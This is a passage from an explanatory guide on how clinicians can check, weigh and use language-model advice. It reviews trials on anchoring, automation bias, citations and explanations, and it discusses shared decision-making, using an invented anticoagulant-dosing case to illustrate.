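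The AI-first doctors took about ten and a half minutes per case, and the AI-second doctors took about a minute longer. That difference could also be due to chance, though it grew to a minute and a half when the researchers left out six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions.

Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design for the gain, since the first Goh trial had found none on the same cases. Their explanation has some support, because the model alone did no better than it had in 2023. But under this design, doctors also pasted the whole case into the model, which may have helped more than the table of disagreements did. They were also more used to generative AI than the doctors in the earlier trial, and they had volunteered for a study about it.

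### Keeping the two opinions independent

The trial found that the model anchored on the doctor's diagnoses. Everett and colleagues compared the doctor's list of three diagnoses with the model's own list in a sample of 58 cases. The model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the doctor had gone first, compared with 3% when the model had gone first. The model had been explicitly told to disregard the doctor's answers while forming its own opinion, so this kind of instruction evidently isn't enough to make a model's opinion independent.

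They suspect that doctors in the AI-first group also anchored on the model, as radiologists have done in earlier studies. That is plausible, but it would make the 3% odd, because those doctors read the model's list before writing their own and still hardly ever took all three diagnoses from it.

An example with invented numbers shows what a doctor loses when a model only repeats her opinion. She makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and is right in 800. A model is right in 900, and its mistakes are independent of hers. They agree in 740 cases and are right in 720 of those, so when the model agrees with her, she has a 97% chance of being right. The model also contradicts 180 of her 200 mistakes.

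Now suppose she tells the model her answer each time, and in half the cases it repeats what she told it. They agree more often, in 870 cases, but their agreement is weaker evidence that she is right, because the shared answer is correct in only 760 of those cases, or 87%. The model now contradicts 90 of her mistakes instead of 180.

Doctors often seem to think first and check with a model second. Most of the 17 German trainees whom Dreher and colleagues interviewed in 2026 described doing this, and nine used a model to verify an assessment they had already made. One, who had already thought the case through, said they "really just want it confirmed". Family doctors often work alone, and the same trainee pointed out that in a hospital you would call the senior physician. But nine trainees also worried about false security, including one who noticed that a matching answer was reassuring but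 that the reassurance might not be justified. Another mentioned that a leading question can produce an answer that seems to confirm the doctor's first idea.

Mr Hollis's doctor can avoid much of this by forming a view and writing it down first, then leaving that view out of the prompt. Asking "I'm thinking of 2.5 mg because he's frail, do you agree?" encourages the model to agree, so the doctor could instead ask "Which anticoagulant, if any, would you give this man, and at what dose?" The trial didn't test this approach, because its AI-second doctors pasted their answers in with the case, but the approach keeps the doctor's and the model's judgements independent of each other.

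A written answer also lets a doctor see whether she has changed her mind. Nearly all the trainees said the decision remained theirs, although three admitted a model had strongly influenced them or nearly done so. In the trial, 14 of the AI-second doctors sent the model nothing beyond the required input, and all 14 still changed something after reading its analysis.

Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) measured such changes more directly in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*. They showed 50 US doctors a video of a patient with chest pain, played by either a white man or a Black woman. The doctors answered questions about risk and treatment, received GPT-4's recommendations and could then revise their answers. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for the white man and from 63% to 80% for the Black woman, so the advice helped about equally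 in both cases. As in the Everett trial, no group reconsidered its answers without AI, but a second look alone probably wouldn't produce gains this large.

### Asking for a critique

A doctor who asks the model to critique a plan deliberately gives up its independent opinion. Computer critiques of doctors' plans are much older than language models. ONCOCIN, a Stanford program that advised on cancer drugs, irritated doctors because they had to override its recommendation whenever they preferred a slightly different plan. In 1983 Langlotz and Shortliffe described a new version that took the doctor's plan first and commented only on differences that mattered.

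A critique can be short and specific. If Mr Hollis's doctor writes "apixaban 2.5 mg twice a day", the model can reply that he meets only one of the three conditions for the lower dose. That point might be easy to miss in a full consultation. Software can also run the check in the background and alert the doctor only when it finds a problem. Clinics in Kenya have tried this with real patients.

A model asked to critique a doctor's plan may miss what the plan leaves out. Given a list of drugs and doses, it will tend to comment on those and may overlook whether anyone has checked for anaemia. The doctor can reduce this risk by asking what is missing, or by getting an independent opinion in one conversation and the critique in a new one.

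### Asking only in selected cases

If each consultation takes two extra minutes, as in the management trial, a doctor who consults the model about all 25 of her patients adds 50 minutes to her day, while consulting it about only five adds ten. But the effect on time is uncertain. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies that measured time and found no overall difference, but the estimate ranged from about four minutes saved to five minutes lost.

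Consulting the model selectively could keep most of the benefit. In the Everett trial, the model's help mainly reduced the number of very poor answers. In more than half of the cases where doctors gave their own answer before seeing the model's, their score for the final diagnosis and next steps didn't change. If doctors could tell which cases they were about to get badly wrong, they could consult the model only for those.

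Doctors mostly can't tell when they are wrong, because feeling sure is a poor guide to being right. The trainees tended to consult the model when a case seemed unclear, which is sensible but misses the mistakes a doctor feels sure about. A fixed rule based on facts about the patient would catch more of these. For instance, the doctor could consult the model whenever she starts an anticoagulant in someone with kidney disease, such as Mr Hollis, however simple the case looks.

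Another reason not to consult the model every time is that relying on AI could weaken a doctor's ability to think independently. Eleven of the 17 trainees feared this. Their interviews can't show whether it happens, but a doctor who decides most cases without the model still practises thinking independently.

### Why a pair may not beat the model

In all three trials that scored the model alone, it scored at least slightly higher than the doctors who used it. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found in their pooled results that clinicians with a model did not consistently do better than the model alone in studies that also tested clinicians without one. Documentation improved with a model's help, but about 26% to 36% of the output still contained factual errors. Wang and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

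Bokov and colleagues discuss this meta-analysis and another from 2026 by Chen and colleagues. Bokov and colleagues report that clinicians with a model do better on average than clinicians without one on several measures of diagnosis. The size of the gain varies a lot between models, study designs and types of case. They also warn of substantial risks of bias in the studies and of publication bias. If researchers are quicker to publish trials in which the model helped than trials in which it didn't, the pooled gain will be too large, however carefully the results are averaged.

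The same pattern appears outside medicine. According to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 experiments in many fields and found that people with AI did better than people alone in 85% of them. On average, though, the combination did slightly worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, especially in decision-making tasks.

*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (BMJ Digital Health & AI, 2026) treats results like these as a challenge to the "fundamental theorem" of informatics. But Charles Friedman, who proposed the theorem in 2009, claimed only that a person with an information resource does better than the same person without it. The theorem still holds if a doctor using the model does better than the doctor alone but worse than the model alone. The 2023 trial, in which doctors with GPT-4 barely improved,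 is a stronger challenge to the theorem.

The doctor and model from the earlier example show how a pair's accuracy can fall between the doctor's and the model's. If their opinions are independent, they disagree in 260 of the 1,000 cases, with the model right in 180 and the doctor in 80. The pair's accuracy depends on how well the doctor settles these disagreements.

| How she settles disagreements | Right decisions out of 1,000 |
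|---|---|
| She always keeps her own answer | 800 |
| She picks the right answer half the time | 850 |
| She always takes the model's answer | 900 |
| She picks the right answer 80% of the time | 928 |

To beat the model, the doctor has to settle more than 69% of the disagreements correctly. If she does no better than a coin toss, her score will be halfway between her own unaided score and the model's. With any rule, beating the model becomes harder as the model becomes more accurate. To correct it, she needs knowledge the model lacks or skill at spotting the kinds of mistakes it makes.

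Doctors seem to contribute something, even on written cases. *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions*, a trade-press summary of a 2025 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, reports that pooled opinions from clinicians improved models' rankings of possible diagnoses. This differs from one doctor using a model, because pooling several opinions cancels out some of their individual mistakes.

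### What written cases leave out

In a written case, the doctor and the model have the same facts because someone has already taken the history, examined the patient, chosen the tests and left out most of what didn't matter. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that their trial assumed these skills rather than assessing them. They add that models may have an advantage because their training text often includes cases in this format. The model tested "alone" therefore relied on clinicians' work, as did the one given emergency notes in the *Science* paper.

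A doctor who disagrees with the model about a real patient can show she is right by gathering new information, for instance by weighing the patient and finding that the recorded weight is out of date. Trials that use completed cases can't measure the benefit of doing this, because the doctor can't examine the patient.

Management depends even more on such facts. The 2025 management trial's report gives the example of a 2 cm shadow found by chance in the upper part of a lung. An immediate biopsy may be best for a hospital patient who is unlikely to come back. Another scan may be a better next step for someone reluctant to have an invasive procedure, and for someone with a short life expectancy, the doctor might only repeat the scan from time to time. A doctor has to find out facts about her patient that a case writer would simply decide.

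Written cases probably understate what clinicians add, but they may also overstate how well clinicians check a model's answers. Trials with deliberately wrong advice show that doctors can make errors by following a model. The doctors in the Everett trial had a quiet hour, instructions to put quality before quantity, and a reminder that the model could be wrong. One participant noticed that the model had described a patient as having a fever when the recorded temperature was 99.6°F (37.6°C), below the usual threshold of 100.4°F. The model's next reply acknowledged the error when the doctor raised it, but a doctor with a full waiting room might never have done so.

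## Checking the advice and deciding whether to follow it

The doctor in the Everett trial who caught the mistaken fever only had to compare the model's words with a temperature on the page. Few errors are that easy to catch. When software marks a suspicious spot on a scan, a radiologist can look at it. But Sánchez (2026) hypothesizes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in diagnosis, that to check a page of treatment advice, a doctor may have to do much the same reasoning she would have done without it. If so, a doctor with ten minutes per patient can't check everything and has to decide what to check first.

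### A checking order

Suppose Mr Hollis's doctor describes him to the model as "nearly 80". The answer recommends apixaban at 2.5 mg twice a day because of his age and kidney function, and links to the drug's US label. She can check it in five steps:

1. Confirm the facts the model used.
2. Find the fact that decides the advice.
3. Open the source and read what it says about that fact.
4. Look for what the answer left out.
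5. Accept, amend or reject the advice.

The clinician checks the facts first because an error in them undermines all the advice that depends on it, and finding one often takes only seconds. Mr Hollis is 79, his latest creatinine is 1.6 mg/dL, and he still weighs 72 kg on the clinic's scales.

She can find the deciding fact by asking, for each fact, whether the advice would change if that fact were different. His fall doesn't affect the dose, but his age does, because his creatinine meets one of the label's three conditions and being 80 rather than 79 meets a second.

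The link opens a real label, but the label sets the age limit at 80, which makes his dose 5 mg. A doctor who only glances at it might think it supports the answer, because it mentions 2.5 mg, age and creatinine.

Omissions, which made up most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found, are harder to spot. She will probably catch more of them if she writes a short list of what the answer should cover before she reads it. For a new anticoagulant, the list might include kidney function, other drugs, past bleeds, whether the patient can manage the pills, and a blood count, which this answer doesn't mention.

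She therefore changes the advice to apixaban 5 mg, with a blood count first. This sequence is a practical suggestion rather than a tested protocol, though researchers have studied parts of it, especially how doctors use sources and when they change their minds.

### Automation bias

Automation bias, first described in aviation, is the tendency to accept automated output without enough scrutiny. Sánchez reviews a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers had made up the suggestions, with the first ten correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced radiologists' fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Real products make mistakes much less often, and the ratings had no consequences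 for patients, so the drop in practice may be smaller.

Doctors can also miss a problem because the software didn't flag it. In another study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Doctors might similarly miss what a language model omits if they treat its answer as complete.

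*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. That is worrying for treatment advice, which is often harder to verify than a mark on a scan.

Doctors also sometimes trust AI advice too little. Medical Economics describes "algorithm aversion", in which people distrust and override an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate than they are. About 75% of studies on the subject find this effect, and it is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. A doctor who rejects all AI advice avoids automation bias but gets no benefit from the advice.

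### Measuring both mistakes

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures in 2023 that separate these mistakes:

- **Adoption of correct advice** (relative AI reliance, or RAIR) covers cases where the clinician was first wrong and the AI right. It is the share in which she changed to the AI's answer.
- **Resistance to incorrect advice** (relative self-reliance, or RSR) covers cases where the clinician was first right and the AI wrong. It is the share in which she kept her answer.

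A doctor who always followed the AI would score 100% on adoption and 0% on resistance, while one who never followed it would score the reverse.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used both measures in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, then answers with links to the passages it used. CORA's answers came from Llama-4 Scout, which a hospital can run on its own computers. In summer 2026, 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice exam questions, making 736 decisions in all. They first answered each question alone. They then saw CORA's answer and its sources, rated whether each source supported the answer, and kept or changed their own answer.

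Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and one did worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

The next table and the calculations after it are derived from the counts that Chanda and colleagues report.

| Who was right at first | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Physician and CORA | 473 | 467 |
| Only CORA | 171 | 110 |
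| Only the physician | 48 | 31 |
| Neither | 44 | 0 |
| All decisions | 736 | 608 |

Adoption of correct advice was 110 out of 171, or 64.3%, and resistance to incorrect advice was 31 out of 48, or 64.6%. Together they nearly determine the final accuracy:

accuracy ≈ (473 + 171 × RAIR + 48 × RSR) ÷ 736

With the reported rates, the formula predicts 614 right decisions, six more than the physicians made. It assumes that physicians who are right will keep their answers when they see that CORA agrees, but in six cases the physician switched to a wrong answer.

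The physicians would have been right 644 times (87.5%) if they had always followed CORA, and 692 times (94.0%) if they had chosen the correct answer whenever either they or CORA had it. They therefore got less from CORA than they could have, mainly because they didn't adopt its correct answer in 61 cases, while they rejected a wrong answer in only 31. They were right in about a third of these 92 cases, well short of the general condition for an override to help.

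The formula also shows why average accuracy is a poor measure of safety. Raising adoption by 10 percentage points would add about 17 right decisions, while raising resistance by the same amount would add about 5. A company could therefore improve its product's average results by making doctors more credulous, even if they also became much worse at catching its mistakes. This gets easier as the model becomes more accurate, because resistance matters in fewer cases.

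When either the physicians or CORA, but not both, were right, always following CORA would have corrected 61 decisions that the physicians got wrong and made wrong 31 that they got right. Always following CORA would therefore be worse for patients if each new mistake did more than about twice as much harm as each correction prevented.

### From exam questions to patients

The 87.5% figure from exam questions is not a good reason to follow a model blindly in a clinic. Every exam question had an official answer among the options, and the question writer had already chosen the relevant facts. Mr Hollis's doctor has no answer key for checking whether she or the model is right, and some of the information she has may be out of date.

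The questions also suited CORA. Chanda and colleagues drew them from the 45.5% of their collection for which the software rated the evidence it found as sufficient. They separately tested the system on open-ended questions from recent case reports that could not have been in the model's training data. With Llama 4, it answered 62.2% of these correctly. The two scores aren't directly comparable because only the first test offered answer options, but a doctor who expected 87.5% accuracy on unusual cases would probably be disappointed.

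The study also can't show how much of the physicians' gain came from CORA, because they reconsidered every question and no group did so without CORA. No group used ordinary search tools, either. The physicians' adoption and resistance might also differ in a clinic, where they would have less time to read sources and more opportunity to examine the patient.

### How much a citation should count

The physicians relied heavily on the sources. When they were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 92% of cases if they thought none of the sources supported CORA's answer, but in only 34.8% if they thought at least one did.

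| Physician's view of the sources | Adopted CORA's correct answer | Resisted CORA's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The figures for wrong answers come from only 48 decisions, so the true resistance rate with apparent support could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 53%. Chanda and colleagues also didn't assign good and bad sources at random, and the physicians rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who already doubted her own answer may have found the sources more convincing. The study therefore doesn't prove that the sources changed anyone's mind, though it would be surprising if they had no effect.

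The counts also give an estimate of how much the physicians *should* have relied on their view of the sources. The physicians thought the sources supported CORA's advice in 71% of the cases where only CORA was right (121 of 171) and in 48% of those where only the physicians were right (23 of 48). Apparent support was about one and a half times as common when CORA was right. In the terms used earlier for the broken leg, this is weak evidence, which raises the odds that CORA is right from about 3.6 to 1 to about 5.3 to 1.

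The physicians treated apparent support from CORA's sources as much stronger evidence than it was. When they disagreed with CORA, they switched to its answer, whether it was right or wrong, 75% of the time if they saw support and 25% of the time if they didn't. CORA was right in 84% of the disagreements where they saw support and 67% of those where they didn't, which was still twice as often as the physicians were right.

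These numbers depend on the model and the questions. With a less accurate model, the physicians should have rejected many more answers. A source that seems to support an answer is weaker evidence than it feels. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which citations made non-experts trust a model's answers more, even when the researchers had picked the citations at random.

A source can be about the right disease and drug without showing that the answer is correct. The software helped the physicians check this by highlighting the relevant sentences, whereas a doctor in a clinic often has to open a link and find the passage herself. Even with this help, in nearly half of the cases where the physicians had first been right, they thought the wrong answer was supported.

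She can test a source by asking whether the passage would read differently if the other answer were right. A page that lists apixaban's 2.5 mg and 5 mg tablets would read the same whichever dose suited Mr Hollis, so it can't help her choose. She can use the sentence that sets the age condition at 80. Chanda and colleagues suggest that software could help by showing whether a source proves the answer or only covers the same subject, and by requiring an explicit check before a doctor changes her mind. They haven't tested either idea yet.

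### Doctors shown deliberate errors

CORA's mistakes arose naturally, so there were few to study. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) instead planted errors in their trial, *Trust or Verify?*, which involved 44 doctors in Pakistan. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to write prompts and critically evaluate a model's output.

Between June and August 2025, the doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ordinary references and recommendations from GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced. Half could see the model's original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model.

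*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors who received the original advice scored 84.9% on average and those who received the altered advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The first diagnosis on the doctor's list was right in 90.5% of cases with the original advice and 76.1% with the altered advice.

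If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, an average gap of 14 points over all six cases means a gap of about 28 points on the three with errors. That is a large loss for doctors who had been taught to look for mistakes and didn't have to consult the model. But as Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped, and untrained doctors might have done even worse.

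The trial also compared wrong advice with right advice and had no group working without advice. Some of the gap may therefore come from right advice raising scores rather than wrong advice lowering them. For example, if doctors scored 78% on their own, 85% with right advice and 73% with wrong advice (these numbers are invented), right advice would account for 7 points of the 12-point gap and wrong advice for 5.

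Other experiments suggest that wrong advice does leave doctors worse off than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that the accuracy of 223 healthcare professionals in a simulated diagnostic study fell well below its starting level when the AI was wrong.

Another possible objection to the trial is that wrong information from any source might harm reasoning. The doctors might have done just as badly if a senior colleague had given them the same errors, in which case "automation bias" would be a misleading name for the result. The trial didn't include this comparison, so it can't rule this out. Sánchez cites an experiment that supports the objection, in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether researchers attributed it to an AI or a human expert.

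The objection is a good one, but it is more about why the harm happens than whether it does. A wrong diagnosis is just as bad for the patient if the doctor would have believed the same advice from a colleague. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy. Warnings about AI might help if doctors make these mistakes because they trust machines too much. But if they make them because they build on whatever information they receive, they need to check the content of the advice, whoever gave it.

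*Human AI dyads need new evaluation models* summarises a 2026 article in which Rodman and Zwaan argue that researchers should test whether a clinician with AI does better than a clinician reasoning alone. A trial in which the AI's advice is wrong in half of the cases can't show this for a model that is wrong much less often. However, if researchers know how much good advice helps and how much bad advice hurts, they can estimate how often the advice would have to be bad before doctors were better off without it.

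### Whether explanations help

The figures for such an estimate come from Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), who tested an older kind of AI in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. In the study, 457 US hospital clinicians reviewed written cases, with chest X-rays, of patients whose lungs were failing, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be the cause. Without AI help, they were right 73.0% of the time.

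Each clinician then saw three cases with predictions from a standard AI model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Half the clinicians also saw explanations, which were images marking the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction.

| | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
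| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Among clinicians using the biased model, those who saw explanations of its advice did only about 2.3 points better than those who didn't, and the difference could easily be chance. The explanations should have exposed the bias, since some highlighted features unrelated to the diagnosis. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of low bone density in patients over 80.

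Without explanations, the harm from the biased model was about four times the benefit from the standard one. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that if clinicians got advice from the biased model in more than about one case in five, and from the standard model in the rest, they would do better with no AI. The true benefit and harm are both uncertain, so the threshold could be quite different, but a model can make clinicians do worse overall even if it is wrong in only a minority of cases.

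Marks on an X-ray are hard to interpret, and a language model's written reasons might be easier to judge. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). They gave each of 101 US radiologists 20 cases with scans. Some worked without AI, and the others saw one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

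Radiologists who saw an AI model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors.

Their other results give little support to that explanation. When both the diagnosis and the reasoning were wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step version 30.4% of the time. They followed equally wrong output without a proper explanation 30.6% of the time, so the reasoning evidently didn't make them any better at rejecting mistakes. Part of the advantage may be that GPT-4 was right more often when it had to reason step by step, in 80% of cases rather than 75%. Spitzer and colleagues found that the advantage remained when they adjusted for this, but disappeared in cases where every version of the output was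 equally right or wrong. That comparison is also inconclusive, because it left out many of the cases in which the format could have made a difference.

The list of five had a clearer disadvantage. When its first diagnosis and the explanation were both wrong, radiologists chose that diagnosis 80.0% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages doctors from considering other diagnoses. A doctor who asks for a list should therefore still consider what else the diagnosis could be.

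Other research on explanations is mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026), a review of 45 studies, found that explanations can increase trust but may also lead clinicians to trust wrong recommendations. In one experiment covered by *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons were 82.5% accurate when reading brain scans alone, 87.7% with AI, and 88.5% with AI and explanations. The increase from adding explanations wasn't statistically significant.

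Timing may also matter. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians deferred especially strongly to a language model when they saw its explanation first. This is another reason for a doctor to write down her own view before she asks the model.

### Warnings about a particular answer

A general warning that "AI can make mistakes" applies to every answer, so it can't help a doctor decide which ones to check. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, by the same team as *Trust or Verify?*, tested something more specific. The study gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

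Half of the doctors saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw two cues. The first was the model's accuracy on a benchmark, to give them realistic expectations. The second was a score and a traffic light for each case, based on the average rating from three language models of different families.

Doctors with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The plausible range runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit could be small or substantial. Because the doctors saw both cues together, the trial can't show which one helped. The traffic light seems more likely to have helped, since a figure for overall accuracy doesn't show which answers are bad.

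The trial may overstate how well such a light would work in a clinic. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so other models had a good chance of spotting them. When a model makes its own mistake, models trained on similar text may make the same one. If an outdated dose appears on hundreds of websites, all three checking models might approve it, and the doctor would see a green light next to a wrong answer. She would probably be less careful than if she had seen no light.

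Still, a doctor can do a version of this without special software. She can give the same facts to a model from a different company, without mentioning the first answer. If the two answers differ, she knows which points to check. Even if they agree, she still has to check the fact that decides the answer, because both models relied on what she typed.

### Accepting, amending or rejecting

In a multiple-choice test, a physician can only keep her answer or change it. Real advice has several parts, and some can be right while others are wrong. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that measures such as trust, reliance and acceptance often fail to capture when AI is useful to clinicians. For example, the answer about Mr Hollis had the right drug and the wrong dose, so neither "followed" nor "rejected" describes what his doctor should do with it.

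She can accept the parts that pass her checks. If the error came from a wrong fact, she can correct the fact and ask again, preferably in a new conversation that leaves out the first answer and her own opinion. A corrected fact can change more than one part of the plan, so adjusting the dose herself isn't always enough.

She should reject the advice only for a reason she can point to, such as a fact the model got wrong, a source that contradicts the advice, or something she learned from the patient. If she only has a sense that the advice is wrong, the CORA results suggest caution, since the physicians who kept their own answers over CORA's were wrong more often than right. Unlike those physicians, though, she can gather more information by repeating a blood test, phoning the pharmacist or asking a cardiologist.

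How thoroughly she checks the advice should depend on how much harm a mistake would do and how easily she could reverse it. If the advice is to give Mr Hollis paracetamol instead of ibuprofen for his hip, a quick check is enough. If the advice is to avoid all anticoagulants because he has fallen once, she should check much more carefully before she agrees, because a stroke could leave him unable to live at home, even though doing nothing can feel like the safer choice.

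She also needs a reason for accepting advice. Sánchez cites the medical ethicist Daniel Sokol, who recommends that clinicians be able to justify accepting or rejecting advice with reasons other than that the system gave it, and that they record those reasons. For Mr Hollis, the note could read: "Model suggested apixaban 2.5 mg on age and creatinine. He is 79 and weighs 72 kg, so 5 mg by the label. Recheck creatinine and weight before he turns 80."

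## Deciding with the patient and disclosing the use of AI

Mr Hollis's doctor now has a dose she can defend, but he hasn't agreed to take the drug. She has learned a good deal about strokes and bleeds in people like him from the guideline, the label and the model. None of these sources can show her whether he would rather risk a stroke or a bleed.

In shared decision-making, the clinician contributes knowledge of the treatments, the patient contributes knowledge of his own life and priorities, and they choose together. This matters most when a decision is preference-sensitive, meaning that the best choice depends on how the patient weighs the possible outcomes. Whether to give antibiotics for bacterial meningitis is rarely preference-sensitive, because almost every patient would want them.

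### Where AI can enter the conversation

*A three-talk model for shared decision making* (Elwyn et al., 2017) divides the conversation into three parts. In "team talk", the doctor explains that there is a choice, offers to help with it and asks about the patient's goals. In "option talk", the doctor and patient compare the alternatives, including no treatment, and the chances of benefit and harm with each. In "decision talk", the patient works out what he prefers and they agree on a plan that reflects it. Team talk is easy to skip, and a patient who is told "I'm starting you on apixaban" may never learn that he could have said no.

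Real consultations often fall well short of this. Couët and colleagues (2015) reviewed 33 studies in which observers scored how much clinicians involved patients in decisions, and the average score was about 23 out of 100. That average is too low to be explained by doctors who might score badly only because they have known a patient for twenty years.

Before the visit, a model can list the options. For Mr Hollis these are apixaban twice a day, a different anticoagulant once a day, no anticoagulant, or a device that closes off the part of the heart where most of the clots form, which is an option for some patients who can't stay on an anticoagulant. The danger is that the list leaves out an option, which he then can't choose unless someone else mentions it.

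A model can also estimate outcomes, such as how many of 100 similar men would have a stroke with each option. His doctor should check where such a number comes from. It may come from a tested risk score or a pooled trial result, which she can look up, but the model may also have stated it fluently without any source.

Finally, the model can propose a choice, but any proposal depends on an assumption about how bad a bleed is compared with a stroke. If she asks for a proposal before asking Mr Hollis how he compares the two, that assumption won't be based on his view.

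### Two patients with the same chart

The College of Chest Physicians recommends an anticoagulant for men with Mr Hollis's score, which means its panel thought nearly all of them would want one. His kidney disease makes bleeding more likely, so suppose the decision is much closer for people like him. The numbers below are invented.

| Of 100 people like him, over two years | Without the drug | With the drug |
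|---|---|---|
| Have a stroke | 8 | 5 |
| Have a major bleed | 3 | 5 |

The drug prevents 3 strokes and causes 2 major bleeds. With these numbers, the earlier formula for weighing bleeds against strokes becomes:

net benefit per 100, in strokes = 3 − (2 × badness of a bleed relative to a stroke)

The drug is worth taking only for a patient who considers a bleed less than 1.5 times as bad as a stroke. At 1.5 times, the result is zero.

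Mr Hollis wants to go on living at home. He knows that a stroke could suddenly end that, and he considers a bleed, which he pictures as a frightening week in hospital, about half as bad as a stroke. For every 100 people who feel as he does, the drug prevents 3 strokes but causes bleeds that are together as bad as 1 stroke, so its net benefit is equal to preventing 2 strokes.

Mr Crane, another invented patient, has the same chart as Mr Hollis. His wife spent her last month in intensive care after a bleed, and he dreads that more than anything a stroke could do to him. He considers a bleed twice as bad as a stroke. For 100 people like him, the drug prevents three strokes but causes two bleeds, which he counts as equal to four strokes. By his weighting, the drug does as much net harm as causing one extra stroke.

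So Mr Hollis should take the drug and Mr Crane should not, although no blood test or score could distinguish them. A model that gave both men the same advice would be wrong about one of them, even if all its risk estimates were correct.

Hardly anyone can say how many times worse one illness is than another, and a doctor doesn't need to ask. She can show the patient the table and ask which column he would rather be in. She should also find out whether he fears a bleed because of how bad it would be or because of how likely he thinks it is. If Mr Crane believes that half the people on these drugs bleed, she can correct him, and he may change his mind. If he knows the figure is 5 in 100 and still dreads a bleed, he hasn't made a mistake.

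The estimates also matter, but more for some patients than for others. If the drug caused 3 extra bleeds instead of 2, the break-even figure would fall from 1.5 to 1. Neither man's answer would change, but a patient who considered a bleed 1.2 times as bad as a stroke should switch from taking the drug to refusing it. If the drug caused only 1 extra bleed, the figure would rise to 3, and even Mr Crane would do better with the drug. A doctor who gets an uncertain estimate from a model can repeat the calculation with a higher and a lower number, and look for a better estimate only if the patient's answer changes.

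Doctors may weigh these outcomes differently from patients. In *Differences between perspectives of physicians and patients on anticoagulation in patients with atrial fibrillation*, Devereaux and colleagues (2001) asked 63 doctors and 61 people at high risk of the condition how many extra serious bleeds they would accept among 100 people on warfarin over two years. On average, the patients would accept about 17 and the doctors about 10. The question was hypothetical for the patients, but the result suggests that a doctor who relies on her own sense of the balance will withhold warfarin from some people who would want it.

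### Whether AI advice revives paternalism

For much of the twentieth century, doctors commonly decided what was best and told the patient afterwards. In 2019 the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall argued that AI could bring this back in another form. Her example was Watson for Oncology, which IBM no longer sells. Specialists at a New York cancer hospital trained it, and it used a patient's record to sort treatments into green (recommended), amber (worth considering) and red (not recommended). It also ranked them by how long patients survived free of disease.

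She argues that the best treatment for a patient depends partly on what he values, since some people with advanced cancer would give up months of life to avoid more chemotherapy. Watson ranked treatments for every patient by a single value, longer life. Its display didn't present this as a value, so a doctor and patient could easily mistake the green list for a medical finding. In her view, patients would then defer to the computer about what is best for them, instead of to the doctor.

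McDougall considers the objection that the doctor and patient can still discuss his wishes once they have the list. She answers that the patient would then be reacting to somebody else's ranking, when his values should have shaped it from the start. Research on anchoring gives her answer some support. A patient who would have preferred comfort care has to argue for an option in the red section after his doctor has already read the options in green.

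She wants AI systems to be "value-flexible", meaning that they can rank the options by each patient's own priorities. She doesn't conclude that doctors should avoid AI.

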